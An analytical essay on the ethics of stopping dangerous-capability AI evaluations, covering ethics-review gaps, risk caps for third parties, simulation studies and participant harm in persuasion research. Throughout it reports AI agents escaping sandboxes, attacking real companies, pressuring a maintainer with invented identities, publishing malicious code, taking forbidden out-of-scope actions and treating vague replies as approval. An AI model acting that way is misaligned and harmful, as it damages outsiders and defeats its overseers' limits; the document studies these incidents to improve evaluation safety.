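| Change during an AI evaluation | Effect on risk | What the same logic implies |
|---|---|---|
| End a run that is attacking a real company | Removes an immediate danger | Act now, report afterwards |
| Cut internet access after an agent contacts a stranger | Removes an immediate danger | Act now, report afterwards |
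| Shorten all future runs as a precaution | Lowers a remote risk | Get approval, and pause if the wait seems unsafe |
| Switch off another safeguard because the model keeps refusing | Adds risk | Get approval first |
| Restart after closing the known escape routes | Adds risk compared with staying halted | Get approval first |
| Run new experiments to learn why the model attacked | Asks a new question | Get approval first |

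OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the value of waiting. Restarting was safer than continuing unchanged but riskier than staying halted. An independent reviewer would probably have asked what would stop the agents from finding another way out.

### Does a stranger count as a human subject?

Under the Common Rule, a living individual is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening in their life or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living individual is also a human subject if an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies them. A company is not a living individual, so Hugging Face could not be a human subject, although its staff and users could be.

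It is harder to decide whether the maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured was a research subject. The rule counts communication as interaction, the agent exchanged messages with the maintainer, and AISI later analysed the agent's activity. Using software to send the messages doesn't seem to excuse the investigators, since a researcher who uses an automated mailing system is still contacting people. But the rule refers to communication "between investigator and subject", and AISI neither planned the contact nor wanted to learn anything about the maintainer. The maintainer was therefore probably not a subject of the original exercise. That could change if evaluators later used the messages to study how people respond to pressure from an agent.

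People whose details are in a stolen database may fit the definition better. If the database that Claude Opus 4.7 reached identified a company's customers, and Anthropic kept and analysed those records, the customers might qualify because the private-information part of the definition doesn't require interaction. An older trade report, *Third-party status gets further revision*, lists factors that boards should consider for third parties, including how much information the researchers collect about them and how sensitive it is. But those factors concern studies designed to collect a lot of private information about third parties, and a cyber evaluation isn't designed to do that.

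Classifying these strangers as research subjects would not help them much anyway. Researchers normally need a subject's consent in advance, and they cannot ask someone whom an agent will pick halfway through a run. Researchers can more usefully ask what the rules require for people who are affected by a study but are not its subjects.

US officials know about this gap. OHRP (2021), the federal office that oversees human-subjects protection, held a workshop on research that affects third parties who do not meet the definition of a human subject. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, then considered how far boards should weigh such risks. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (SACHRP, 2022) names bystanders, communities and members of the research team among those a study can endanger, and acknowledges that the risks may be significant.

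The Common Rule gives people outside a study very little protection. Institutions need procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve "risks to subjects or others", so an attack on a stranger during a covered study would have to be reported. But the conditions for approving a study, the exception for urgent changes, and the power to suspend a study for unexpected serious harm mention only risks to subjects. Read literally, the rule would let a researcher change the plan at once to protect a volunteer, but not to protect a stranger whom an agent is attacking.

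The rule doesn't require researchers to keep a test running, and a board seems very unlikely to punish someone for protecting the stranger. A board could also close part of the gap by making containment a condition of approval. It could then suspend the study for any breach of containment, whoever was harmed, because the researchers would have broken its conditions.

### Harm from using the results

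Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is effects on public policy, which suggests that the limit is meant to keep boards from blocking studies whose conclusions they dislike. It seems sensible for most social science.

Ethics review weighs the benefits and risks of dangerous-capability evaluations unevenly. A board reviewing an uplift study of laboratory work can count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, including what developers would learn about the safeguards the model needs. It can count the volunteers' stress or injury as a risk. But if the published method later helps someone cause real harm, that harm falls outside the board's responsibility. A study could therefore pass ethics review easily even though its greatest danger lies in its results. Biosecurity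 policy deals with some of that danger separately.

The instruction does not excuse harm that happens during the test. When an agent breaks into a company, the damage comes from running the experiment, not from applying its findings. A board that ignored an escape on this ground would misread the rule, although it would still face the problem that the victims are not subjects. It is less clear how the rule applies to material that remains after a test. The instructions that AISI's agent left on GitHub were a direct product of the test, but a stranger who used them a year later would arguably be applying knowledge gained from it.

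### Tests that fall outside the rules altogether

Most of the 2026 tests would not have gone to an ethics review board. The Common Rule covers research with human subjects that a participating federal department conducts, supports or regulates. It normally doesn't apply to a company that pays for tests of its own model. AISI is a British body that was testing software, so neither the Common Rule nor the UK's rules on medicine trials would normally apply to its work.

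Even a federally funded test could fall outside the rule. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A published benchmark would fit that definition, but a private check on whether one model is ready for release might not. The rule also excludes authorised operational activities in support of national security, which might cover some government testing of AI models. Even a test that counts as research is not covered if it has no human subjects.

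AI researchers already apply that last point. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks whether a paper describes the risks to study participants and whether an ethics board approved the work. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for automated red-teaming, answers "NA" on the ground that the work involves no human subjects. That answer is fair, but it would be equally fair for a test of an agent with open internet access, so readers can learn little from it about risks to people outside the study.

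Some researchers go beyond the rules and address risks that can arise even in studies without human subjects. The ethics statement of *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) says the researchers will not publish their raw collection of harmful responses but will share it on request with other researchers and affected developers. It also warns that people who review automated red-teaming output face much the same exposure to disturbing material as manual red-teamers.

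This gap existed before AI, and an earlier Congressional Research Service report lists whether the Common Rule should apply to research without federal funding as an open policy question. Even without new legislation, a department head may require research that the department conducts, supports or regulates to follow some or all of the rule, even if the rule would not otherwise cover it. A department could use this power to bring its own automated cyber evaluations under review, but it could not apply the power to a private company's tests unless it already had some authority to regulate them.

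### Rules written for computing research

Computer-security researchers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. They studied live malicious software, networks of hijacked home computers and stolen data, and their experiments could hurt people who did not know about the study. In *The Menlo Report* (2012), a working group led by David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally adapted the principles of medical research ethics to this kind of work. The report is guidance with no legal force, although the US Department of Homeland Security paid for it.

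Its main change is that reviewers should first ask whether the research has "human-harming potential", rather than whether it involves human subjects. Researchers should identify everyone the work could affect, including users, network owners and victims of computer crime, and respect individuals who "are not targets of research yet are impacted". By this standard, every cyber evaluation with a possible route to the internet would need an ethical assessment.

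One example in *The Menlo Report* resembles the incidents of 2026. A researcher runs live malware on an isolated platform to watch how criminals control it. Despite several layers of protection, the malware might escape and infect other computers. The report does not forbid the experiment, but says reviewers should weigh the risk against the likely benefit and against the problems users already face every day, such as crashing programs and ordinary infections.

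The comparison with everyday risk works better for an accidental malware infection than for an attack by an AI agent. Most computer users will come across malware at some point, so one accidental infection may add little to the risk they already face. Few will encounter an agent that invents several people to pressure them. Everyday cybercrime is therefore a weak excuse for exposing people to the more targeted attacks that a capable agent can carry out.

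*The Menlo Report* also asks researchers to plan for harm that happens despite their precautions. They should prepare procedures and a list of people to contact, and should consider notifying the affected parties before the damage spreads. If they cannot reach everyone, they may be able to notify a service provider that can act on its users' behalf. They should prepare even for unlikely events if the consequences could be severe.

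Evaluators could adopt this advice immediately. They can list the code registries, hosting services and network providers that an agent would probably pass through, even though they cannot list every company it might attack. If anyone had been watching when Mythos 5 published its harmful code, the registry would have been the obvious organisation to contact first. Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations after confirming its first break-ins, even though it had no new attack to contain by then.

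*The Menlo Report* is vaguest about timing and thresholds. It sets no deadline for telling victims, and it says there is no agreed definition of a "serious adverse event" in computing research. British medicine trials have precise deadlines, but these are for notifying the regulator and ethics committee. An evaluator who wanted a complete rule would need to combine Menlo's duty to tell victims with a fixed deadline for doing so. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey) works through real and invented cases, which may help with the judgements that the principles leave open.

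### Should ethics boards review these evaluations?

The main argument for review is that somebody other than the evaluators should approve the risk to outsiders. OpenAI's own staff decided to continue in June and to restart in July. A board would also force evaluators to answer questions before the first run, such as who could be hurt, who would notice, and who has the authority to end the test.

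Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, points out that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules to prevent escapes, while no such rules covered AI agents. More recently, Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, called for safeguards on risky private uses of advanced models as well as on public releases. This is broader than ethics review, but testing a model with reduced safeguards is a good example of a risky private use.

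Speed is the most practical objection to committee review. Even the UK's 14-day fast route would take longer than the few days Irregular typically has for a whole job. Evaluators also change prompts and tools constantly and could not send each change to a committee.

A review board could approve a programme of tests in advance, including the permitted networks, the safeguards that evaluators may remove and the range of changes they may make. The Common Rule already lets a chairperson or a single experienced reviewer approve minor changes to an approved study. Evaluators would need a new decision only for a test that went beyond the agreed limits, and they could make an emergency stop without permission. Review would mainly delay new and riskier tests, where some delay seems worthwhile.

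Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards with little computing knowledge may mistake a risky project for one that needs no full review. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus among specialists on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. A typical hospital board would struggle to judge whether a sandbox is secure, and even an expert board would probably have missed the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape.

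Boards can bring in outside experts, but the Common Rule does not let those experts vote, so a specialist board would be better for frequent testing. Such a board could assume that the sandbox will fail at some point, rather than try to find every flaw, and ask whether someone is watching, how quickly they can cut the connection, and whom they will call. These questions require less technical knowledge than a security audit, and good answers would have limited several of the 2026 incidents.

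Developers also have reasons for secrecy. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says it is understandable that OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, though he adds that problems are easier to find when more people examine a system. But ethics review does not require publishing such details. Wijk and colleagues read OpenAI's unredacted transcripts on terms that let the company redact their report. A board could work under similar terms and be required to publish its decisions in general language.

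Secrecy makes the board's independence more important, because outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The Common Rule bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but it requires only one member with no other tie to the institution. A developer could meet that standard with a board almost entirely of its own employees. For tests whose effects could reach the public, a board with an outside majority and the power to order a stop would be a better safeguard.

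## If harmful outputs are the data, which harms are a reason to stop?

An injury to a participant in a drug trial is a reason to consider stopping, because it may mean something is wrong with the drug. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a working attack is the result the evaluators were testing for. A rule to stop at the first dangerous output would end most tests as soon as they began to work. It would also miss harm caused by actions that look safe, such as a polite message that tricks a stranger into approving a file.

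The output alone is little help in deciding whether to stop a test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's Zero Energy range, which simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company. The agent has to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. AISI ran all the tests with the internet off, so 23 successful takeovers of a simulated corporate network gave it no reason to stop.

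### Four reasons to stop

The clearest reason to stop is an effect outside the agreed scope. In AISI's July exercise, as OpenAI describes it, the agents could attack the simulated networks and retrieve a flag, but could not interact with systems beyond the range. Attempts at forbidden actions are much more common than forbidden effects. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

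If each run has a 12.6% chance of an attempt, a batch of 20 independent runs has a 93% chance of including at least one, so evaluators who stopped the whole batch each time would rarely finish a batch. If the attempt stays inside the sandbox, they can end that run and continue the others. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to end any run that violates its scope. If something gets out of the sandbox, evaluators should halt the whole batch, because the other runs probably share the same weakness.

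Harm to anyone who did not consent is a separate reason to stop, because a target can be in scope without everyone affected having agreed. When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 about the real company it had attacked, the model's most likely explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Even if that had been true, the 433 users whose records the model found had not agreed to anything. A person can also be harmed without any damage to a system. In the January incident, the model read one individual's personal information, and changing the passwords afterwards doesn't undo that.

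A test can create a hazard that outlasts it even when the model stays in scope. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model also found and used two flaws unknown to the maintainers, which OpenAI then began disclosing to them. The test had produced a working attack on widely used software. A short pause seems reasonable in such a case, so that the evaluators can secure the transcripts and warn the maintainers before more runs uncover more flaws.

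Evaluators should also stop when the evidence already settles the decision they have to make, even if nobody has been hurt.

### How much evidence is enough

Which harms are a reason to stop depends on what the result is for. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues point out in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that ranking models, choosing between them and testing them during development require different levels of statistical power, so a fixed number of tests will be wasteful for some purposes and unreliable for others.

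Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that one success proves a model has a dangerous capability, but failures cannot prove that it doesn't. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Repeating the first test a thousand times would have given a more precise estimate of the initial success rate, but it would still have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

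A success is useful data only if it is genuine. A fault in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so their 23 successes show what they can do from a position partly inside the network. More runs would have had the same fault, so AISI plans a new version that tests one starting position outside the network and another inside.

AISI has also built optstop, a tool for ending evaluations early. *Optimal stopping* describes how it tracks the range that probably contains a model's true performance. The tool stops sampling when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise lets the evaluation run to its planned length. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the statistics behind it. In trials on public benchmarks, optstop cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the estimated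 scores. Those benchmarks included sets of mathematics and science questions, so the savings may be much smaller for a cyber range with only a dozen long runs. Optstop is meant to save computing costs, but doing fewer runs also leaves fewer chances for a test to reach outsiders.

When outsiders are at risk, evaluators can often stop before they have a precise estimate. Suppose a developer restricts any model that succeeds more than 10% of the time. If testing puts a model's success rate between 26% and 88%, that range is very wide, but all of it is above the threshold, so the developer already has enough evidence to restrict the model.

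The opposite mistake is to stop too soon after a string of failures. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Barnett and Thiergart's example suggests that changing the elicitation may be more useful than adding runs.

### A rule for the next batch

Evaluators can combine these points into a rule. After each batch of runs, they should continue only if all three of these conditions hold:

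1. A plausible result of the next batch would change a decision.
2. The expected value of the batch exceeds its expected harm.
3. The risk to third parties stays under a fixed cap.

The expected value is the probability that the batch changes the decision, multiplied by the benefit of making the better decision. The expected harm is the number of runs, multiplied by the chance of harm in each run and the average size of that harm. If each of n runs has an independent chance p of harming a third party, staying under a cap c means that:

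1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ c

Here n should include every run since the testing programme began. Otherwise, evaluators could get around the cap by splitting a large test into small batches. They should also set the cap before they see any results, because running one more batch is very tempting when a model has nearly succeeded.

Estimating p is the hard part. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, while AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Over 50 runs, the chance of at least one such event would be less than 0.5% at the first rate and about 99% at the second. The two rates don't measure the same thing, and AISI's runs were not fully independent, but the gap is large enough to suggest that p depends heavily on the set-up. Evaluators who have no defensible estimate of p cannot claim to be under the cap, and should make the test safer before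 they run it.

The rule leaves evaluators a lot of freedom in a sealed range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and posed little risk to outsiders, so AISI could reasonably pay for repeated runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 74% to 100%, compared with 29% to 100% for three in three. The narrower interval may help defenders, who need to know whether an attack is a fluke or something a criminal could rely on. Some risk remains, however, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that was also supposed to be isolated.

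### What would fifty more runs buy?

In an invented example, a developer will classify a model as critical, and restrict who can use it, if the model can take over a well-defended corporate network. The model does so in its first run, and reviewers confirm that the success is genuine. The evaluators had planned 50 more runs. Even 50 failures would not change the classification, so the evaluators should stop if that is the only decision to make.

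Now suppose the developer will also have people monitor the model's use around the clock if the model succeeds in more than 10% of runs. Each run has a 0.1% chance of harming an outsider, the average damage would be £2 million, and the cap is 2%. The evaluators think ten more runs have a 20% chance of changing the monitoring plan, and a better plan would be worth £500,000.

| Batch | Expected value | Expected harm | Total risk to third parties | Decision |
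|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 10 runs | £100,000 | £20,000 | 1.1% | Run them |
| Last 40 runs, if 6 of those 10 succeed | Almost nothing | £80,000 | 5.0% | Cancel them |

Six successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%, which is enough to decide the question of monitoring. Forty more runs might narrow the interval to between 45% and 74%. That would look better in a publication but wouldn't change what the developer does.

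If all ten runs had failed, the evaluators would have a better reason to continue, because the true success rate could still be above 10%. But the cap would allow only nine more runs. To go further, they would have to reduce the risk per run or find another way to answer the question.

### Can a large benefit justify harming a stranger?

There is a moral disagreement obscured by the £2 million figure in the example. One view is that evaluators should choose whatever produces the greatest total benefit. If a test harms one company but prevents ten similar break-ins after release, cancelling it leaves more companies worse off, and those ten did not consent to being attacked either. The other view is that evaluators may not harm people who have not consented in order to benefit others, so they have no right to use a stranger's server to gather information, however useful it might be.

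Taken to its limit, the first view would let evaluators keep attacking a company after discovering the mistake, if the data were valuable enough. It also leaves the calculation to people who want the test to go ahead. The second view is unworkable if it rules out every risk to a stranger, since even driving to work imposes some risk on others.

A cap on risk is a compromise that permits small risks of the kind people impose on each other every day and forbids larger ones, even when the expected benefit is enormous. But a cap only makes sense for harm that might happen. Once evaluators know that a run is hurting a stranger, continuing means choosing to hurt that person, so they should stop, whatever the expected benefit. Compensating the victim afterwards is right, but it doesn't mean the victim consented.

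The tested model's own interests might count too, though it is unsettled whether current models have any. In Anthropic's January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the testing software kept it going. Its attempts to quit may have been only a learned response to a hopeless task, not a sign of distress. Still, giving a model a working way to quit has very little downside, and here it would probably also have protected the third party that the model went on to attack.

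### What if stopping leaves a dangerous model unmeasured?

Stopping a test can also put strangers at risk. If nobody discovers that a model can take over corporate networks, its developer may release it with weak protections, and criminals could then use it against thousands of companies. Compared with that harm, one accidental break-in during testing can seem acceptable.

A developer that stops the test can delay the release until a safer test shows whether the model has the capability, or restrict the model as though it does. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the existing protections might not be sufficient for newer models. A delay can cost the developer money and deprive users of a better product, but that is a poor reason to move the risk onto a company that has no part in the test.

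This reply doesn't work for every model. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public, delaying its release is no longer possible. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. They also warn that a powerful, misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before any release. Information about such models is worth more, so the value of testing them should more easily outweigh the harm. But the cap on risk to third parties should stay the same, and evaluators who reach it need a safer way to get the information.

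### When to ask a safer question

The question "Can it do this to a live target?" asks both how skilled the model is and how much real-world resistance it would meet. Evaluators can usually study the skill without a live target. They should change the research question when most of the risk comes from using a live target, or when they reach the cap before settling the decision.

Evaluators could simulate the whole attack, as AISI did with Zero Energy. They could also run a partial test, for example by asking a model to write a malicious software package without giving it a way to publish it. Or they could use a harmless task that requires the same skills, as uplift studies do.

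A safe task is a useful stand-in only if it predicts performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing tasks along many dimensions to measure how similar they are. A stand-in would then have to predict performance on similar tasks that were not used to develop the prediction, with an R² above 0.25. This is a fairly low bar because up to three quarters of the variation in performance could remain unexplained. Even if a stand-in meets it, researchers cannot check whether the prediction holds for the dangerous task without running that task.

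### Studies that removed the outsiders

After its incidents, Anthropic replayed the old transcripts to test what would have stopped its models, without sending a command to any real machine. In replays of one Opus 4.7 transcript, the model took action against the real company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was a long-established business lowered this only to 67%. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. To test this in live runs, Anthropic would have had to let the model act against a real company repeatedly.

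Simulation also allowed an experiment that would be indefensible on the open internet. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of training tasks that were vulnerable to cheating, then tested it in scenarios where another AI model simulated every tool. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated third parties. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cyber scenarios. The experiment provided useful evidence that cheating during training can lead to attacks on outsiders, without any attacks on real third parties.

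AISI's simulated test closely resembled its July incident but involved no real people. AISI published it on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that the victim will later install. According to Punto Informatico, the test environment had no internet access, and AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. GPT-6 Astra then created fake identities, made harmless contributions to win trust, and persuaded a simulated reviewer to accept malicious code.

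Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often sent a request for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Ending these runs at the first forbidden step would have been a mistake, because AISI wanted to measure the forbidden behaviour and no outsider was exposed to it.

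Testing in a simulation doesn't seem to have hidden the problem, since a model that had misbehaved on the real internet also did so in the simulation. In the live July exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol acted out of scope in 1 of its 35 runs, or about 3%. That rate and the simulation's rate come from different set-ups and count different things.

A simulated person provides weaker evidence of how real people would respond. The simulated reviewer accepted the malicious code, but the real maintainer in July refused it. To learn how often people would be fooled, evaluators could recruit programmers who agree to review code in a study, knowing that some of it may be malicious.

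AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since noticing signs of a simulation may have changed the model's behaviour. The choice of scenario also matters. OpenAI reports that, in its own alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Both findings could be right if Astra behaves well in ordinary work but badly in a difficult hacking task with its classifiers off. Someone planning a cyber evaluation should give more weight to AISI's finding.

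Simulations based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of failure, and AISI calls spotting new failures an urgent and open problem. But simulations can provide the estimate of p that the decision rule needs. At 29.2% per run, three live runs of AISI's scenario would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one completed attack. Even if real maintainers stopped nine out of ten of those attacks, the chance would be about 8.5%, more than four times the cap in the invented example.

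## When does the testing harm participants or testers?

Using recruited volunteers instead of strangers lets people choose whether to take the risk, but volunteers can still get hurt. Persuasion studies try to change what participants believe, and companionship studies may lead them to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Testers face a different risk because their job is to produce and read the worst material a model can write. Most of this harm is psychological, so security alerts won't detect it. Evaluators have to ask participants and testers how they are doing and allow them to leave.

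### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

In the best-known case of harm to participants, the participants didn't know they were being studied. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to comment there and measure how persuasive language models are. The Decoder reports that the bots wrote 1,783 comments over four months.

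AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the forum moderators' description of the study's design. A model replied to real posts under invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts to make the replies more personal. The researchers told the moderators they had checked every comment by hand for harm. They had not asked for consent, because revealing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and they admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

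Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* gives the university's account of the ethics review. A researcher then employed there submitted four studies to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024, and this project was the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers did not tell users in advance, and they broke Reddit's rules.

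The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments partway through without consulting the committee first. The researchers' draft confirms the personalisation, but the claims about its timing and the missing review come from the moderators. If they are right, this was a serious breach, because profiling strangers to influence them adds risk, and ethics rules normally require approval before such a change.

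The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as part of the approved study. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission for such experiments. The committee's chair replied that the university had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator, and that the committee would be stricter in future. But the committee had no legal power to prevent publication, and the university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

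The moderators went public on 26 April. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers at first called the study low-risk and said its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, while Reddit banned their accounts and prepared formal legal demands. Within days they decided not to publish, a decision the university said they made "of their own accord" (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), and they later apologised.

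The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. On this account, the study may also have continued under the approval of an institution that no longer employed the person running it, so it is unclear who could have ordered it to stop.

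### How much harm did it do?

The university relayed the researchers' view that the bot had done little harm, but outside researchers disagreed. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler points to users' reactions as evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether the forum can still work if its members suspect they are arguing with bots. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says the bot's posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category.

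Neither the university's replies nor the moderators' statement reports any measurement of distress. The researchers could not have asked users about distress during the experiment without revealing it, so "minimal" was largely an assumption. Their manual check was also a weak safeguard, since it let the invented rape victim through.

Participants who become upset can usually protect themselves by withdrawing, but people can't withdraw from a study they don't know about. The researchers therefore had to be more willing than usual to stop the whole experiment. They had reason to reconsider continuing when the committee recommended more openness, when they changed the method, and when Reddit removed some of their accounts for breaking its terms. They should at least have paused before personalising the arguments, because the new method exposed people to something the committee had not assessed.

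The researchers could also have asked the moderators first. Hurst compares the moderators to the head of a school, whose permission researchers need before they study the pupils. The moderators say they would have refused this experiment, but they regularly help researchers who approach them beforehand. They also point out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. An offline test cannot show how a live user would respond, but that doesn't entitle researchers to override a refusal.

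Withholding the results may deter others, which was one of the moderators' aims, but it does not help the people who had already confided in a fake counsellor. Studies without bots can also cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a separate team that retracted a paper after complaints. The lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress the paper had caused the community the team had studied.

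### Persuasion with consent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested a similar capability on people who had agreed to take part. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first two, AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control did, while elite debaters raised it by about 8 points more than the control.

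The studies had ethics approval, and participants consented. They could end the conversation after two exchanges, and it could last no more than ten. Hackenburg and colleagues keep the transcripts private under an AISI policy, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

The fourth experiment used real money. After talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p over the control, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The 1,528 people who talked to the AI gave roughly £325 extra in total, and nobody could lose more than £1. A test with larger sums would reveal more about fraud, but some participants might lose money they needed.

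Participants who consented could still come away with false beliefs. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants were very poor at noticing the false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But leaving people with false facts is harmful even when changing their minds about a policy isn't, and the follow-up measured only opinions, so it doesn't show how many false facts people still believed.

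If those facts had been corrected before the follow-up, it would have measured the combined effect of the persuasion and the correction. The paper's main text doesn't describe a debriefing, though one may have taken place. If evaluators have to choose, they should correct false claims at once and accept weaker evidence about how long persuasion lasts, because the immediate effect is usually enough to establish that a model is persuasive.

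Covert persuasion can also be studied among recruited participants. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

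This weakens the Zurich researchers' case for secrecy, at least for dangerous-capability evaluations, which are meant to measure the most a model can do. The open conversation in Kalla's experiment came much closer to that maximum. But Kalla's chatbot didn't pose as a human survivor of abuse, so the experiment doesn't settle the Zurich team's exact question.

### Stopping for one participant or for everyone

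The simplest way to stop the testing from harming a participant is to let them leave. They should not have to give a reason or lose pay for the time already spent, and they should be able to ask the researchers to delete their data. Withdrawals can bias the results by making a harmful model look less harmful than it is, because the people who leave may be the ones it upset most. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group.

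Some distressed participants won't ask to leave. Researchers can decide beforehand to end a conversation and bring in a trained person if a participant shows certain signs, such as mentioning self-harm or describing past abuse. In a study with thousands of conversations, losing one to a false alarm matters little.

Studies that involve deception also need a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they hid and why. Swissinfo describes work on misinformation research by Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that researchers may disguise a study's exact purpose, for example by saying that it concerns news consumption in general. But participants must know from the start that they are in a study and explicitly agree to the use of their data.

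A general warning that "some claims were false" is a poor correction because participants can't tell which ones. The researchers should list the false claims from each participant's conversation, then ask the participant about them again to see whether the correction worked. With 37 claims per conversation, they would probably need software to check them. They could instead restrict the model to claims checked beforehand, but that would make it less persuasive, and the test might then understate its capability.

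Companionship studies need a gentler ending because someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for two months may miss it, and an abrupt stop could cause the distress the researchers are trying to prevent. They can tell participants the end date at the start, reduce the conversations gradually and offer contact with a person. If the chatbot starts encouraging self-harm, the researchers should disconnect it immediately and have a person take over.

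Researchers should stop the whole study when a problem with one participant has a cause that also affects the others. For example, if the model has started inventing medical advice, everyone using it is at risk. If an ordinary conversation reminds someone of a recent death, ending that conversation may be enough. Researchers should also pause the study after a single very serious event that it may have contributed to, such as a suicide attempt, without waiting for proof of the connection.

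For milder harm, researchers need to count cases and compare the total with what they expected. Suppose they expect 2% of participants to become distressed, and 6 of the first 100 do. If the true rate were 2%, six or more cases would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so the researchers should pause and look for a cause. They should also compare the groups. Six cases in the group using the persuasive model and none in the control group would suggest a problem with the persuasion, while similar numbers in both would suggest a problem with the topic or the recruitment.

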